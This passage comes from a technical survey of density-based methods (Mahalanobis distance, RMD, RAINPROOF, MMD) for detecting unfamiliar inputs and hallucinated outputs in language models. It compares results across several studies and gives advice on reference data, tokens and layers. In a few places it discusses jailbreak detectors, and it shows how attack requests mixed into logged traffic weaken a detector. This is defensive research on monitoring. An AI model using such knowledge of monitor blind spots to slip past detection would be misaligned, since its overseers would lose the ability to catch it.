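| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| *Translation* | | | | | |
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.609 | 0.786 |
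| News discussions, 2015 (development) | 0.496 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.733 | 0.858 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test) | 0.494 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.739 | 0.861 |
| Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.482 | 0.355 |
| Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.838 | 0.939 |
| IT texts | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.959 |
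| Noisy Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.922 |

Perplexity did poorly except on the far shifts in summarization. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means the summarizer was usually more confident about them than about BBC articles.

In summarization, the choice between input and output mattered only for the near shifts. Ren and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from reference summaries. The copyright notice fits this explanation because it looks nothing like a BBC summary, even though a CNN article reads much like a BBC article.

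Bad summaries probably explain only part of the output score's performance. If the score only responded to bad summaries, it would miss every CNN article that the model summarized well, and an AUROC of 0.958 is too high for many such misses. The decoder's states also depend on the encoder's states through attention, so an unfamiliar article can affect the output vector even when the summary is fine.

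In translation, RMD worked better on the input than on the output for eight of the nine test sets, but by only 0.012 on average across all nine. With plain MD, the output score was better on eight of the nine. So these experiments are weak evidence for preferring the input in translation. A translation has to follow its source closely, which may be why the two scores carry much the same information.

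Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to separate the task vectors from the background vectors. Its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.997 with input vectors and 0.989 with output vectors. The input vectors therefore contained enough information to recognize these articles, but the Gaussian distances captured it poorly.

Scoring the output did not solve the problem with legal texts, which share many words with the training data. RMD's AUROC was 0.355, even lower than on the input. Plain MD was close to chance and RMD was well below chance, so the legal texts must generally have been farther from the web background than familiar sentences were. RMD subtracts this distance, which made the legal texts look more typical.

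### A repeat of the experiments in 2026

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, ran most of these tests again with PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, four of the five AUROCs came out much the same:

| Score | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.690 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.814 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.627 |
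| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.934 |

The exception is plain MD on the output, which fell from 0.944 to 0.627. The difference in reference data may explain the drop. Hofmann and colleagues say they computed the output vectors from summaries the decoder generated for each training article, whereas Ren and colleagues used human-written summaries. Whatever the cause, the advantage of the output score for near shifts is well supported only for RMD.

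With the threshold set to accept 95% of the BBC articles, output RMD missed 25% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 63% for input RMD.

Hofmann and colleagues also propose a method that learns token weights instead of averaging the tokens equally. On the same articles, it reached 0.975 on the input and 0.935 on the output. Like the logistic regression result, this suggests that the weak input results come from the scoring method, not from a lack of information in the encoder's states.

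RMD failed again on the legal texts, with AUROCs of about 0.30 for both the input and the output. Perplexity did much better in translation than in the earlier study. Its AUROC on IT texts was 0.913, compared with 0.343. Averaged over eight test sets, its AUROC was 0.723, slightly above plain MD on the output (0.715) but below RMD (0.791).

Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation because the source sentence leaves little freedom in wording, while an article has many equally good summaries. This may explain why perplexity did better on translation than on summarization in their tests, but not why the earlier translation results were so different. Hofmann's team trained their translation model for 100,000 steps, while Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million, so the usefulness of perplexity may depend a lot on the model.

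### Inputs that make a model confidently wrong

In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) tested harsher shifts: sentences with shuffled words, input in the wrong language, and text from very different sources. They used encoder-decoder models for translation, summarization and question answering. They compared MD with likelihood and with ensembles, which measure how much several separately trained copies of a model disagree.

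Their English-German system shows how likelihood can fail. Given a French sentence, it often copied the sentence unchanged and assigned the copy a high probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the likelihood-based uncertainty for one such sentence was 0.05, while MD on the encoder states was 0.97. Most of the ensemble methods did worse than guessing on French input.

A question-answering model behaved similarly when asked in Russian for the capital of Romania. It produced gibberish, with a higher average token probability than its correct answer to the same question in English. MD was 0.02 for the English question and 0.94 for the Russian one.

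For translation they also compared the two sides directly, with plain MD:

| System | Shifted test set | Encoder (input) | Decoder (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | Transcripts of audiobooks | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| English-German | Reddit comments | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| English-Russian | Transcripts of audiobooks | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| English-Russian | Reddit comments | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The input score was better in all four cases, by 0.06 to 0.12. This supports scoring the input more clearly than the experiments of Ren and colleagues, in which plain MD did better on the output for translation. The perfect score on transcripts is less impressive than it looks, because the example transcripts that Vazhentsev and colleagues print are entirely in capital letters.

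### Using output probabilities instead of hidden states

Darrin and colleagues designed RAINPROOF for models that reveal their token probabilities but not their hidden states. At each step, it measures how far the model's distribution $p$ over the next token is from a reference distribution $u$, using the Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,u) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,u_i^{1-\alpha}$$

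$\alpha$ controls how much weight unlikely tokens get. In the simplest version, $u$ gives every token the same probability, and the score is the average divergence from $u$ over all steps. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the divergence is 0.06 for the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and 0.88 for (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). A high score therefore means that the model is unusually confident, which makes sense for a system that copies foreign text with high confidence.

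A second version uses reference data. It averages the distributions from all the steps of an output into one, and does the same for each reference output. The score is the divergence between the new output's average and the closest reference average.

Darrin and colleagues tested both versions on translation systems that received a closely related wrong language or text from a new domain, and on a dialog model that received unexpected kinds of conversation. The AUROCs are averages:

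| Score | Wrong language | New domain | New kind of dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| RAINPROOF without reference data | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| RAINPROOF with reference data | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| MD | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

So detecting shifts doesn't require hidden states. Token probabilities worked at least as well here, provided the score used the whole distribution and not only the chosen token's probability.

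The same study tested whether removing suspicious inputs improves the average quality of the remaining translations. With a threshold that removed about 20% of familiar sentences, MD removed 60% of the sentences in the wrong language. Average quality rose from 50.1 to 55.3 BLEU, because the systems translated those sentences much worse than familiar ones (18.3 against 60.5). MD also removed 63% of the sentences from new domains, but average quality fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.4. The systems translated the new domains almost as well as familiar text (43.3 against 46.9), so removing them did not help.

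### What replaces the encoder in a decoder-only model

In a decoder-only model, the hidden states of the prompt take the place of the encoder's states. For a prompt of $L$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens, with $h_i$ the state at position $i$,

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=L+1}^{L+T} h_i$$

Prompt states differ slightly from encoder states, because an encoder's vector for the first word can reflect the last word of the input.

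Chat prompts also usually begin with fixed instructions from the developer, and the hidden states for these instructions are identical in every request. If the instructions are 400 tokens long, they account for 95% of the averaged tokens when the user's question is 20 tokens long, and 80% when it is 100. The averaged vector therefore shifts with the length of the question, whatever its topic. Averaging only over the user's tokens avoids this.

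The input score depends on the prompt alone. If a model answers the same prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, both attempts have the same input score, so the score cannot show which answer is wrong. The output score can differ between them. But the answer's hidden states also depend on the prompt through attention, so the same sentence has different hidden states after different prompts, and a strange prompt can raise the output score of an ordinary answer. High values on both scores are therefore not independent evidence of a problem.

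### Results on decoder-only models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two sides on decoder-only models. They trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) on simple arithmetic word problems. Other collections of word problems served as near shifts, and branches of mathematics such as geometry as far shifts. These are the AUROCs:

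| Model and shift | Perplexity | Input MD | Output MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, near | 0.594 | 0.603 | 0.445 |
| Llama 2, far | 0.856 | 0.759 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL, near | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.793 |
| GPT-2 XL, far | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.780 |

The input score was better than the output score every time, but on Llama 2 it was barely better than perplexity for near shifts and clearly worse for far ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak output scores to what they call pattern collapse. The answers are short numbers, so very different questions can have the same answer. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4. One set of easy arithmetic answers contained 16,136 tokens but only 14 distinct ones, whereas a sample of 5,000 tokens of translations contained 1,832 distinct tokens.

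Longer answers might therefore help the output score. Wang and colleagues tested this with fully worked solutions, using vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model and taking each of five branches of mathematics in turn as the reference. Over the 20 pairs of branches, the AUROC averaged 0.71 for the solutions and 0.69 for the questions, so the output was no longer at a disadvantage. However, the results for the solutions varied widely, from 0.40 to 0.92.

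The reference set in the main experiment also had only 360 arithmetic training problems, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama 2 vector, so the covariance estimate must have been poor. However, a related score that tracks how MD changes from layer to layer reached 0.926 and 0.988 with the same data.

Hofmann and colleagues scored only the input on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model trained on a broad mixture of text. A decoder-only model predicts every token from the ones before, so it can also compute the perplexity of the prompt. Prompt perplexity beat MD on four of five test sets, with an average AUROC of 0.776 against 0.678. On posts from the message board 4chan, MD had an AUROC of only 0.353, so it usually scored these posts as more typical than the familiar text. The broad training mixture does not define normal input narrowly, which probably makes the task harder than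 for a news summarizer.

### Length effects and reversed rankings

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) examined why input scores can mislead, mainly using Qwen3-0.6B, another small decoder-only model. The "shifts" were differences such as toxic versus non-toxic messages or spam versus ordinary texts. Saghir computed the scores from summaries of how hidden states change across layers, not from simple averages, so the results are only indirect evidence about the input scores described above.

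A score based on the spread and drift of hidden states separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. This fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length, which suggests that the score was mostly detecting length. Length could also affect scores based on averaged hidden states. If the deviations of individual tokens were independent, an average over 10 tokens would have ten times the variance of an average over 100, so short texts would look unusual merely because they are short.

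The other problem remained after matching for length. A distance score fitted on non-hateful tweets reached only 0.444 at detecting hateful ones, although a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. The hateful tweets had a centre farther from the reference mean, but they were more tightly clustered. For a group with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average MD is

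$$(\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

The first term grows as the group's centre moves away from the reference, and the second shrinks as the group becomes more compact. For example, if the vectors are single numbers and familiar texts have mean 0 and variance 1, a shifted group with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 has an average MD of 0.5, half that of the familiar texts. If both groups are Gaussian, treating larger distances as more suspicious gives an AUROC of about 0.41, which means that in most pairs of one familiar and one shifted text, the familiar text would be ranked as more suspicious.

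Not every shift causes this reversal. With the same features and length matching, the distance score reached 0.848 on spam and 0.850 on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules. Still, before relying on a score, a developer should test it on the kind of shift it needs to detect, using texts of similar length.

### Choosing which side to score

The clearest practical difference is timing. An input score needs only the prompt's hidden states, so it is available before the model generates the first token of its answer. The system can then refuse the request or pass it to a person without spending compute on an answer. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses an input score this way. It averages a prompt's hidden states from the second-to-last layer, computes the distance to known safe and known unsafe prompts, and flags the prompt if it is far from both.

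An output score cannot prevent generation, but a system can use it to withhold a finished answer from the user. The score can also be computed during generation. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak defence, computes MD at each step from the average hidden state of the last three tokens. If a system displays text as it is generated, the user may already have seen part of the answer by the time the score rises.

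The type of output matters too. When the output is a single number or multiple-choice letter, the output vectors are likely to be too similar to reveal much, so scoring the input is better for detecting shifts. For summaries of articles that closely resemble the training data, the evidence best supports using RMD on the output. In translation, scoring the input works slightly better, and it can also catch a sentence in the wrong language before the system copies it into the output.

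## Choosing the reference data

A density score measures distance from the texts the developer used to fit the density, so the meaning of a high score depends on those texts. The choice is easy for a summarizer trained on BBC articles, because the developer has the training set. It is harder for general-purpose models, because their makers trained them on vast amounts of text and published little of it, so a developer usually can't draw a sample. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, add that a sample might not help much, because a model's performance on its own training data is probably uneven and may be poor on some tasks. The model may therefore answer poorly even when the input is close to that data.

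It is also unclear which training data should count as normal. Chat models usually learn first from web text, then from instructions with model answers, and then from human preferences. Hofmann and colleagues point out that training in several phases makes the "normal" distribution ambiguous, and that the breadth of the data makes it hard to find text clearly outside it. Saghir avoids the problem by defining out-of-distribution text as text that differs from the reference data chosen for a deployment, even if the model was trained on similar text.

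The main options lead to quite different scores:

| Reference data | What a high score indicates | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The task's training examples | Text unlike the usual text for this task | A well-defined task |
| Answers judged correct | An answer unlike the model's good answers | Correctness labels |
| Logged traffic | A request unlike earlier requests | A system already in use |
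| The prompt itself | An answer unlike its own context | A prompt that contains the evidence |

Broad web text has a different role, as the background corpus in RMD.

### The task's own training examples

A developer can use this option even with a general chat model, provided the product is narrow. Suppose a company uses the model only to answer questions about its insurance policies. It can collect a few thousand of these questions and fit the density to their hidden states. The score then indicates how much a new question differs from the usual ones, so a question about chess would get a high score even if the model could answer it correctly.

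A density score can fail to detect an unwanted property even when the reference data lack it, as happened with hateful tweets. Saghir found the same reversal with non-ironic tweets as the reference (an AUROC of 0.435 on ironic ones) and with non-toxic public comments (0.467 on toxic ones), but no clear reversal in ten other evaluations.

### Only answers judged correct

For scoring outputs, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues took the reference data from the model's own answers and kept only the good ones:

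1. Run the model on the training prompts for a task.
2. Grade each answer $\tilde y$ with a quality measure $Q$.
3. Keep the hidden states of all tokens in answers with $Q(\tilde y) > \tau$, and fit the mean and covariance to them.

For five datasets, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and GSM8k (school mathematics), the reference data included only answers that matched the correct answer exactly. For the other six, which consist of summaries and longer answers, it included only answers with an AlignScore above 0.3. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how well one text supports another. Using these answers as the reference data also avoids comparing machine-written answers with human-written references.

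The tests used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), with a score that averages the distances of an answer's individual tokens. Selection helped consistently. It raised the PRR most, by 0.2 to 0.3, on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

A simple example shows why selection can matter so much. Let each answer be a single number, with correct answers centred at 0 and wrong ones at 3, both with variance 1. The last two columns give the MD of a typical correct answer and a typical wrong one:

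| Answers used for fitting | Mean | Variance | MD at 0 (correct) | MD at 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 40% wrong | 1.2 | 3.16 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| 60% wrong | 1.8 | 3.16 | 1.03 | 0.46 |

When 40% of the answers in the reference data are wrong, the score still ranks the wrong answer as more unusual than the correct one, but the gap is much smaller. At 60%, the order reverses. Selection should therefore help most on tasks where the model often fails, which may explain the large gain on TruthfulQA.

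The exact threshold usually made little difference, except on MedQUAD, where 0.3 worked clearly better than the alternatives. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues attribute this to a low threshold such as 0.1 letting wrong answers into the reference data, and a high one such as 0.8 excluding correct answers. However, they varied the threshold only for methods that also include sequence likelihood and a regression trained on answer quality. These additions could compensate for a poorly chosen reference set, so a plain density score may be more sensitive to the threshold.

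They also tested how much data these combined methods need. On most datasets, 200 to 500 training examples did only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000, but SamSum (summaries of chat dialogues) and MedQUAD needed more. On MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU, fewer than 200 examples beat MSP by a wide margin. The paper describes these numbers as the sizes of the regression's training set, so they may not apply to the density. Using individual tokens makes the covariance easier to estimate when answers are long. For example, 200 answers of 100 tokens give 20,000 vectors, although neighbouring tokens are correlated. On MMLU, where answers had at most three tokens, 200 answers give at most 600 vectors, far fewer than the dimensions of a model with 4,096.

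However, fitting the density now requires correctness labels, which can come from known answers, human annotators or another large language model. Any mistakes in the labels affect the reference data. Agnimo and colleagues compared two language models as judges and found that one marked fewer long answers as hallucinated. The judges still ranked the answers similarly, so the comparison of uncertainty scores hardly changed. A selection rule with a fixed cut-off is more sensitive to the choice of judge, because a lenient judge passes more wrong answers into the reference data even if it ranks answers well.

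A developer with graded answers can also use them in other ways, such as fitting a second density to the wrong answers. A fair test of this method should therefore compare it with other methods that use the same labels.

### Broad web text as background

Ren and colleagues tried to make the background for RMD as general as possible. They chose ParaCrawl over C4 for the translation system because that system works on single sentences. To see how much this choice mattered, they split C4 documents into sentences and repeated the translation tests. These are the AUROCs for RMD on the input:

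| Test set | ParaCrawl background | C4 sentence background |
|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.798 | 0.833 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development) | 0.866 | 0.916 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test) | 0.863 | 0.911 |
| Legal texts | 0.389 | 0.269 |
| Medical texts | 0.840 | 0.811 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| IT texts | 0.959 | 0.924 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.985 |
| Noisy Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.953 |
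| Mean | 0.843 | 0.840 |

The average barely changed, and only the result for legal texts shifted by more than 0.05. Ren and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to the choice of background. But both backgrounds are large, general web corpora, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of background. Hofmann and colleagues consider the choice of auxiliary data crucial because it shapes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. If the auxiliary data differ from the unfamiliar texts encountered later, the boundary may be in the wrong place. They also note that less widely spoken languages may lack a large, varied corpus.

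C4 is the standard example of a background. Vashurin and colleagues name it in their definition of RMD, and Agnimo and colleagues used it with three chat models. It may not suit such models, because C4 consists of web pages, whereas a chat model receives instructions and dialogue, with special markers around each speaker's turn. A chat prompt may be far from C4 because of its format alone. The amount that the format adds to the background distance probably varies with the prompt's length and type, in which case RMD subtracts something unrelated to how rare the content is. If the amount were the same for every prompt, the ranking would not change.

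To fit the background density for outputs, the developer also has to run the model on the background texts. A summarizer can summarize any web page, but a chat model that receives a page without an instruction might summarize it, comment on it or ask what the user wants. The background density would then describe responses to a kind of input that the model seldom receives in practice.

A broad collection of instructions and conversations, in the same format as the real prompts, seems a more natural background than C4, though none of the studies discussed here compares the two. Agnimo and colleagues mention the background corpus as one possible cause of RMD's poor results, but they did not test another corpus.

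Some evidence suggests that subtracting a background helps with general models. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, who also give C4 as their example, compared MD and RMD versions of three supervised methods on two models. The RMD version had the better average rank in five of the six comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports larger gains for vision-language models that operate computers. RMD had a higher AUROC than MD for every open-weight model on every dataset, in one case 0.859 against 0.386. Both studies compare using a background with using none, so they don't show whether C4 is a good background for chat.

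### Logged production traffic

Logged requests are the most direct evidence of what a system normally receives. They include the typing errors, odd formatting and mixture of topics that a curated dataset leaves out, and the inputs can be used without labels. But a new product has no logs. Talur and colleagues describe this problem for chatbots not yet in production, and add that large collections of unlabelled text from the right domain are also hard to find. A developer might start with a small hand-made set and replace it with logged requests once there are enough.

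Logs also contain requests that a detector should flag. Suppose jailbreak attempts of one kind make up 2% of the traffic. In the direction where they differ from ordinary requests, ordinary requests have mean 0, the attempts have mean 10, and both have variance 1. A density fitted only to ordinary requests gives a typical attempt an MD of 100. If the attempts are included in the fit, the mean is 0.2 and the variance 2.96, so the MD falls to 32. Including them would weaken a nearest-neighbour score more, because 10,000 logged requests would contain 200 such attempts, giving a new one plenty of close neighbours.

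Refitting the density every month on the previous month's requests can also hide a slow shift, because the reference data move with it. If the developer also keeps an older reference set and compares new requests with it, the shift becomes visible.

Logged answers are a poor reference for outputs unless someone grades them first, because they include the model's habitual mistakes, which would then count as typical. A developer may also include unsafe examples on purpose, as in *AdaptiveGuard*. Attacks of a kind already in the reference data then get a low distance, so another part of the system has to block them.

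### The prompt itself

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the answer should rely on them. In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) use each prompt as the reference for its own answer. They expected the internal vectors of unsupported answers to differ more from those of the prompt. Computing this distance requires no separate reference corpus, and an unfamiliar topic matters less because it affects both the prompt and the answer.

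Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of vectors without assuming that either is Gaussian. With $x$ and $x'$ for prompt tokens, $y$ and $y'$ for answer tokens, and $k$ for a measure of similarity called a kernel,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

This is the average similarity within the prompt plus the average similarity within the answer, minus twice the average similarity between the two. For example, if the average similarity is 0.5 within the prompt, 0.6 within the answer, and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.1. If the average between them drops to 0.3, the result rises to 0.5.

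The kernel is a Laplacian one,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\lVert x-y\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries. The width $\sigma$ is the median distance between pairs of tokens in the prompt and answer together, so it adjusts to each example.

A raw MMD is hard to compare across texts of different lengths. Oblovatny and colleagues therefore estimate how large it would be by chance if the prompt and answer tokens came from the same distribution. They recompute it 2,048 times with random weights on the tokens. Neighbouring tokens get correlated weights because neighbouring vectors in a text are correlated. The p-value is roughly the share of the recomputed MMDs that are at least as large as the original, and the score is 1 minus the p-value.

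The method takes vectors from individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention operation in each layer. A model of this size has a thousand or more heads, and the method uses at most six. To choose them, the developer scores labelled examples with each head and ranks the heads by the difference in average score between hallucinated and supported answers. The developer then adds heads in that order and keeps the number that gives the best AUROC. The final score is the average over the chosen heads.

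These are the AUROCs for detecting hallucinated answers:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| RAGTruth, news summaries | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| CoQA, conversations about a passage | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| XSum, one-sentence summaries | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

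The method's results are excellent on SQuAD but weak on summaries. Human annotators labelled RAGTruth, while GPT-4o labelled the SQuAD and CoQA answers. RAGTruth also has longer contexts and answers, which Oblovatny and colleagues consider closer to real use. On RAGTruth's two parts, the method and maximum entropy, a simple score computed from the token probabilities, both averaged 0.61 over the three models.

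Choosing heads normally requires labelled hallucinations, but Oblovatny and colleagues also tried using labels from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The results depended heavily on which inference dataset they used. On SQuAD, heads chosen with SNLI gave AUROCs of 0.86, 0.54 and 0.94 for the three models, while heads chosen with the similar MNLI gave 0.41, 0.40 and 0.43, all worse than guessing. A developer without labelled hallucinations could not tell in advance which dataset to use.

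The method can at best detect intrinsic hallucinations, because it compares the answer only with its context. An answer that repeats an error from a retrieved document should get a low score. An answer in another language, or one that correctly adds general knowledge, might get a high score. Very short answers are also a problem because the estimate averages over pairs of different answer tokens, so it cannot be computed for a single-token answer.

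### Transfer to unseen datasets

A general chat model will meet tasks that are missing from any reference set. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested this by leaving out one dataset at a time. They trained their methods on 400 examples from each of the other datasets and tested them on the one left out. SATRMD+MSP is a regression that predicts answer quality from the RMD scores of all layers and the sequence likelihood. HUQ-SATRMD is a hybrid that ranks answers by likelihood alone when their density-based score is low, and otherwise mixes the two rankings. These are the PRRs for Llama 3.1:

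| Dataset left out (quality measure) | MSP | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (ROUGE-L, word overlap) | 0.452 | 0.413 | 0.207 |
| SamSum (AlignScore) | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.314 |
| MedQUAD (ROUGE-L) | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.304 |
| MedQUAD (AlignScore) | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA (AlignScore) | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.122 |
| SciQ, science questions (AlignScore) | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.598 |
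| MMLU (accuracy) | 0.405 | 0.770 | 0.681 |
| Mean rank among eight methods | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.00 |

The hybrid had the best mean rank, but most of its advantage over MSP comes from MMLU. Without MMLU, its average PRR is 0.370, compared with 0.364 for MSP. This small difference is plausible because the hybrid uses likelihood for many of its rankings.

SATRMD+MSP depended much more on having training examples from the test dataset. Its average PRR on the same seven measures was 0.506 with such examples and 0.361 with examples from other datasets, slightly below the 0.370 of MSP, which needs no training. SAPLMA, a classifier trained directly on hidden states, fell further, from 0.348 to 0.075. The density-based features thus transferred better than raw hidden states, though SATRMD+MSP also uses likelihood, which may account for part of the difference. The test included no density score on its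 own, so it did not measure how well the reference density itself transfers.

A developer whose product's tasks change should probably collect graded examples of each important new task. Without such examples, plain likelihood does about as well as the hybrid on most of these datasets.

### A checklist for collecting reference data

Whichever source the developer chooses, the reference vectors should come from the same conditions as the vectors the detector will score. Otherwise the score will partly measure differences in set-up.

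- Use the same chat template, including the system instructions and the markers around each turn. These tokens come before the user's text and affect the hidden states of everything after them.
- Generate reference answers with the same decoding settings. If the reference answers always use the most probable token and the live system samples more freely, ordinary live answers may look unusual.
- Use exactly the same model version, and refit the density after any further training or change in numerical precision. A mean and covariance from the old version do not describe the new version's vectors.
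- Include short and long texts in realistic proportions, since length alone can make a text look unusual.
- Include every language that the system is supposed to handle. With an English-only reference set, an ordinary question in French may get a high score just because it is in French. If the languages form separate clusters, a mixture or one density per language will fit better than a single Gaussian.

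## Choosing which tokens and layers to score

Once the reference data are ready, the developer still has to decide which hidden states to use. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a 50-token answer comes with 1,600 vectors, and a density score has to reduce these to one number. These are the main options for tokens:

| Tokens scored | Advantage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | One vector for a text of any length | Local errors fade, and opposite deviations cancel |
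| Last token | Its state can draw on the whole answer | Whatever happens at the end of the text affects it strongly |
| First answer token | Available at once | It cannot reflect later mistakes |
| Every token separately | Keeps local deviations | Many scores, which still have to become one |
| Tokens of one claim | Shows which statement is doubtful | Something has to find the claims and their tokens |

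The usual choice is to average the hidden states across tokens, but this can dilute an error in a single token. Suppose a 50-token answer is right except for one date, and that token's hidden state differs by a vector δ from what the right date would have given. This difference moves the average by only δ/50. The total shift may be somewhat larger, because the tokens after the date attend to it and their states can change too.

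Using only the last token avoids this dilution. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of feeding hidden states to a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. The last token gave an AUROC 0.011 to 0.023 higher than averaging or taking the maximum over tokens. A classifier that learned its own token weights gained another 0.008.

The end of an answer is often its worst part, because models may repeat themselves, contradict what they wrote or drift off the subject. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the hidden state at the end of the first sentence. This consistently worked better than using the last token. Cutting answers off after the first sentence also improved every other detector tested, though it can't help detect mistakes in later sentences.

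For short factual questions, the best tokens to score may be the answer itself, such as the name or the year. Wang, Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Orgad and others in which these tokens gave the best results. Finding them requires either the correct answer, which a live system doesn't have, or a second language model.

The software must pair hidden states with tokens consistently, because the state used to predict a token is one position earlier than the state computed with that token as input. "Last token" can also mean different things. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses the second-last token for detection after the answer, and a separate setting for detection before generation starts.

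### Scoring every token: ATMD and ATRMD

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues score each token first and average afterwards. They call the result the average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD). For one layer $l$, the procedure is:

1. Take the layer's hidden states for every token in the model's good answers, as described earlier, and compute their mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$.
2. For a new answer of $T$ tokens, compute the MD of each token's state $h_{l,t}$.
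3. Average the distances:

$$\mathrm{ATMD}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_{l,t}-\mu_l)^\top\Sigma_l^{-1}(h_{l,t}-\mu_l)$$

ATRMD does the same with RMD. It needs a second mean and covariance for each layer, fitted to all tokens the model generates for background prompts.

Averaging the tokens' distances preserves deviations that can cancel when the token vectors are averaged first. If one token deviates by δ and another by −δ, the two cancel in the averaged vector, but both raise ATMD because the distances are squared.

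A calculation helps explain a second benefit. Suppose each token's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, the hidden states are independent and Gaussian, and the wrong date adds 1,000 to its token's MD. Ordinary tokens then have an average MD of 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91.

| What the detector scores | Increase due to the wrong date | Standard deviation among ordinary cases | Ratio |
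|---|---|---|---|
| The date token alone | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| ATMD over a 10-token claim | 100 | 29 | 3.5 |
| ATMD over the 50-token answer | 20 | 13 | 1.6 |
| MD of the 50-token averaged vector | 20 | 91 | 0.2 |

The last two rows have the same increase, but averaging 50 distances removes much of the random variation, so the date is easier to detect. Neighbouring tokens in real text are correlated, which reduces this advantage. The example also assumes that a wrong date has an unusual hidden state, which may not be true.

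Using the largest token distance instead of the average, as the first row suggests, would mostly pick out tokens whose hidden states are extreme for reasons unrelated to errors. The last part of this section explains why such tokens occur.

### The layer study

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues measured the PRR of these scores at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the eleven datasets described earlier.

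With averaged vectors, MD, RMD and RDE had PRRs near or below zero in most cases. The scores were informative only on GSM8k, the school mathematics set, and even there they did not beat MSP. Using inner layers did not help, as these scores usually did best at the last layer.

Token-level MD did better on every dataset except SamSum, where all the methods performed about equally. Its best layer was usually in the middle of the model. The exceptions were SamSum and MMLU on Gemma 2, where ATMD did best at the last layer.

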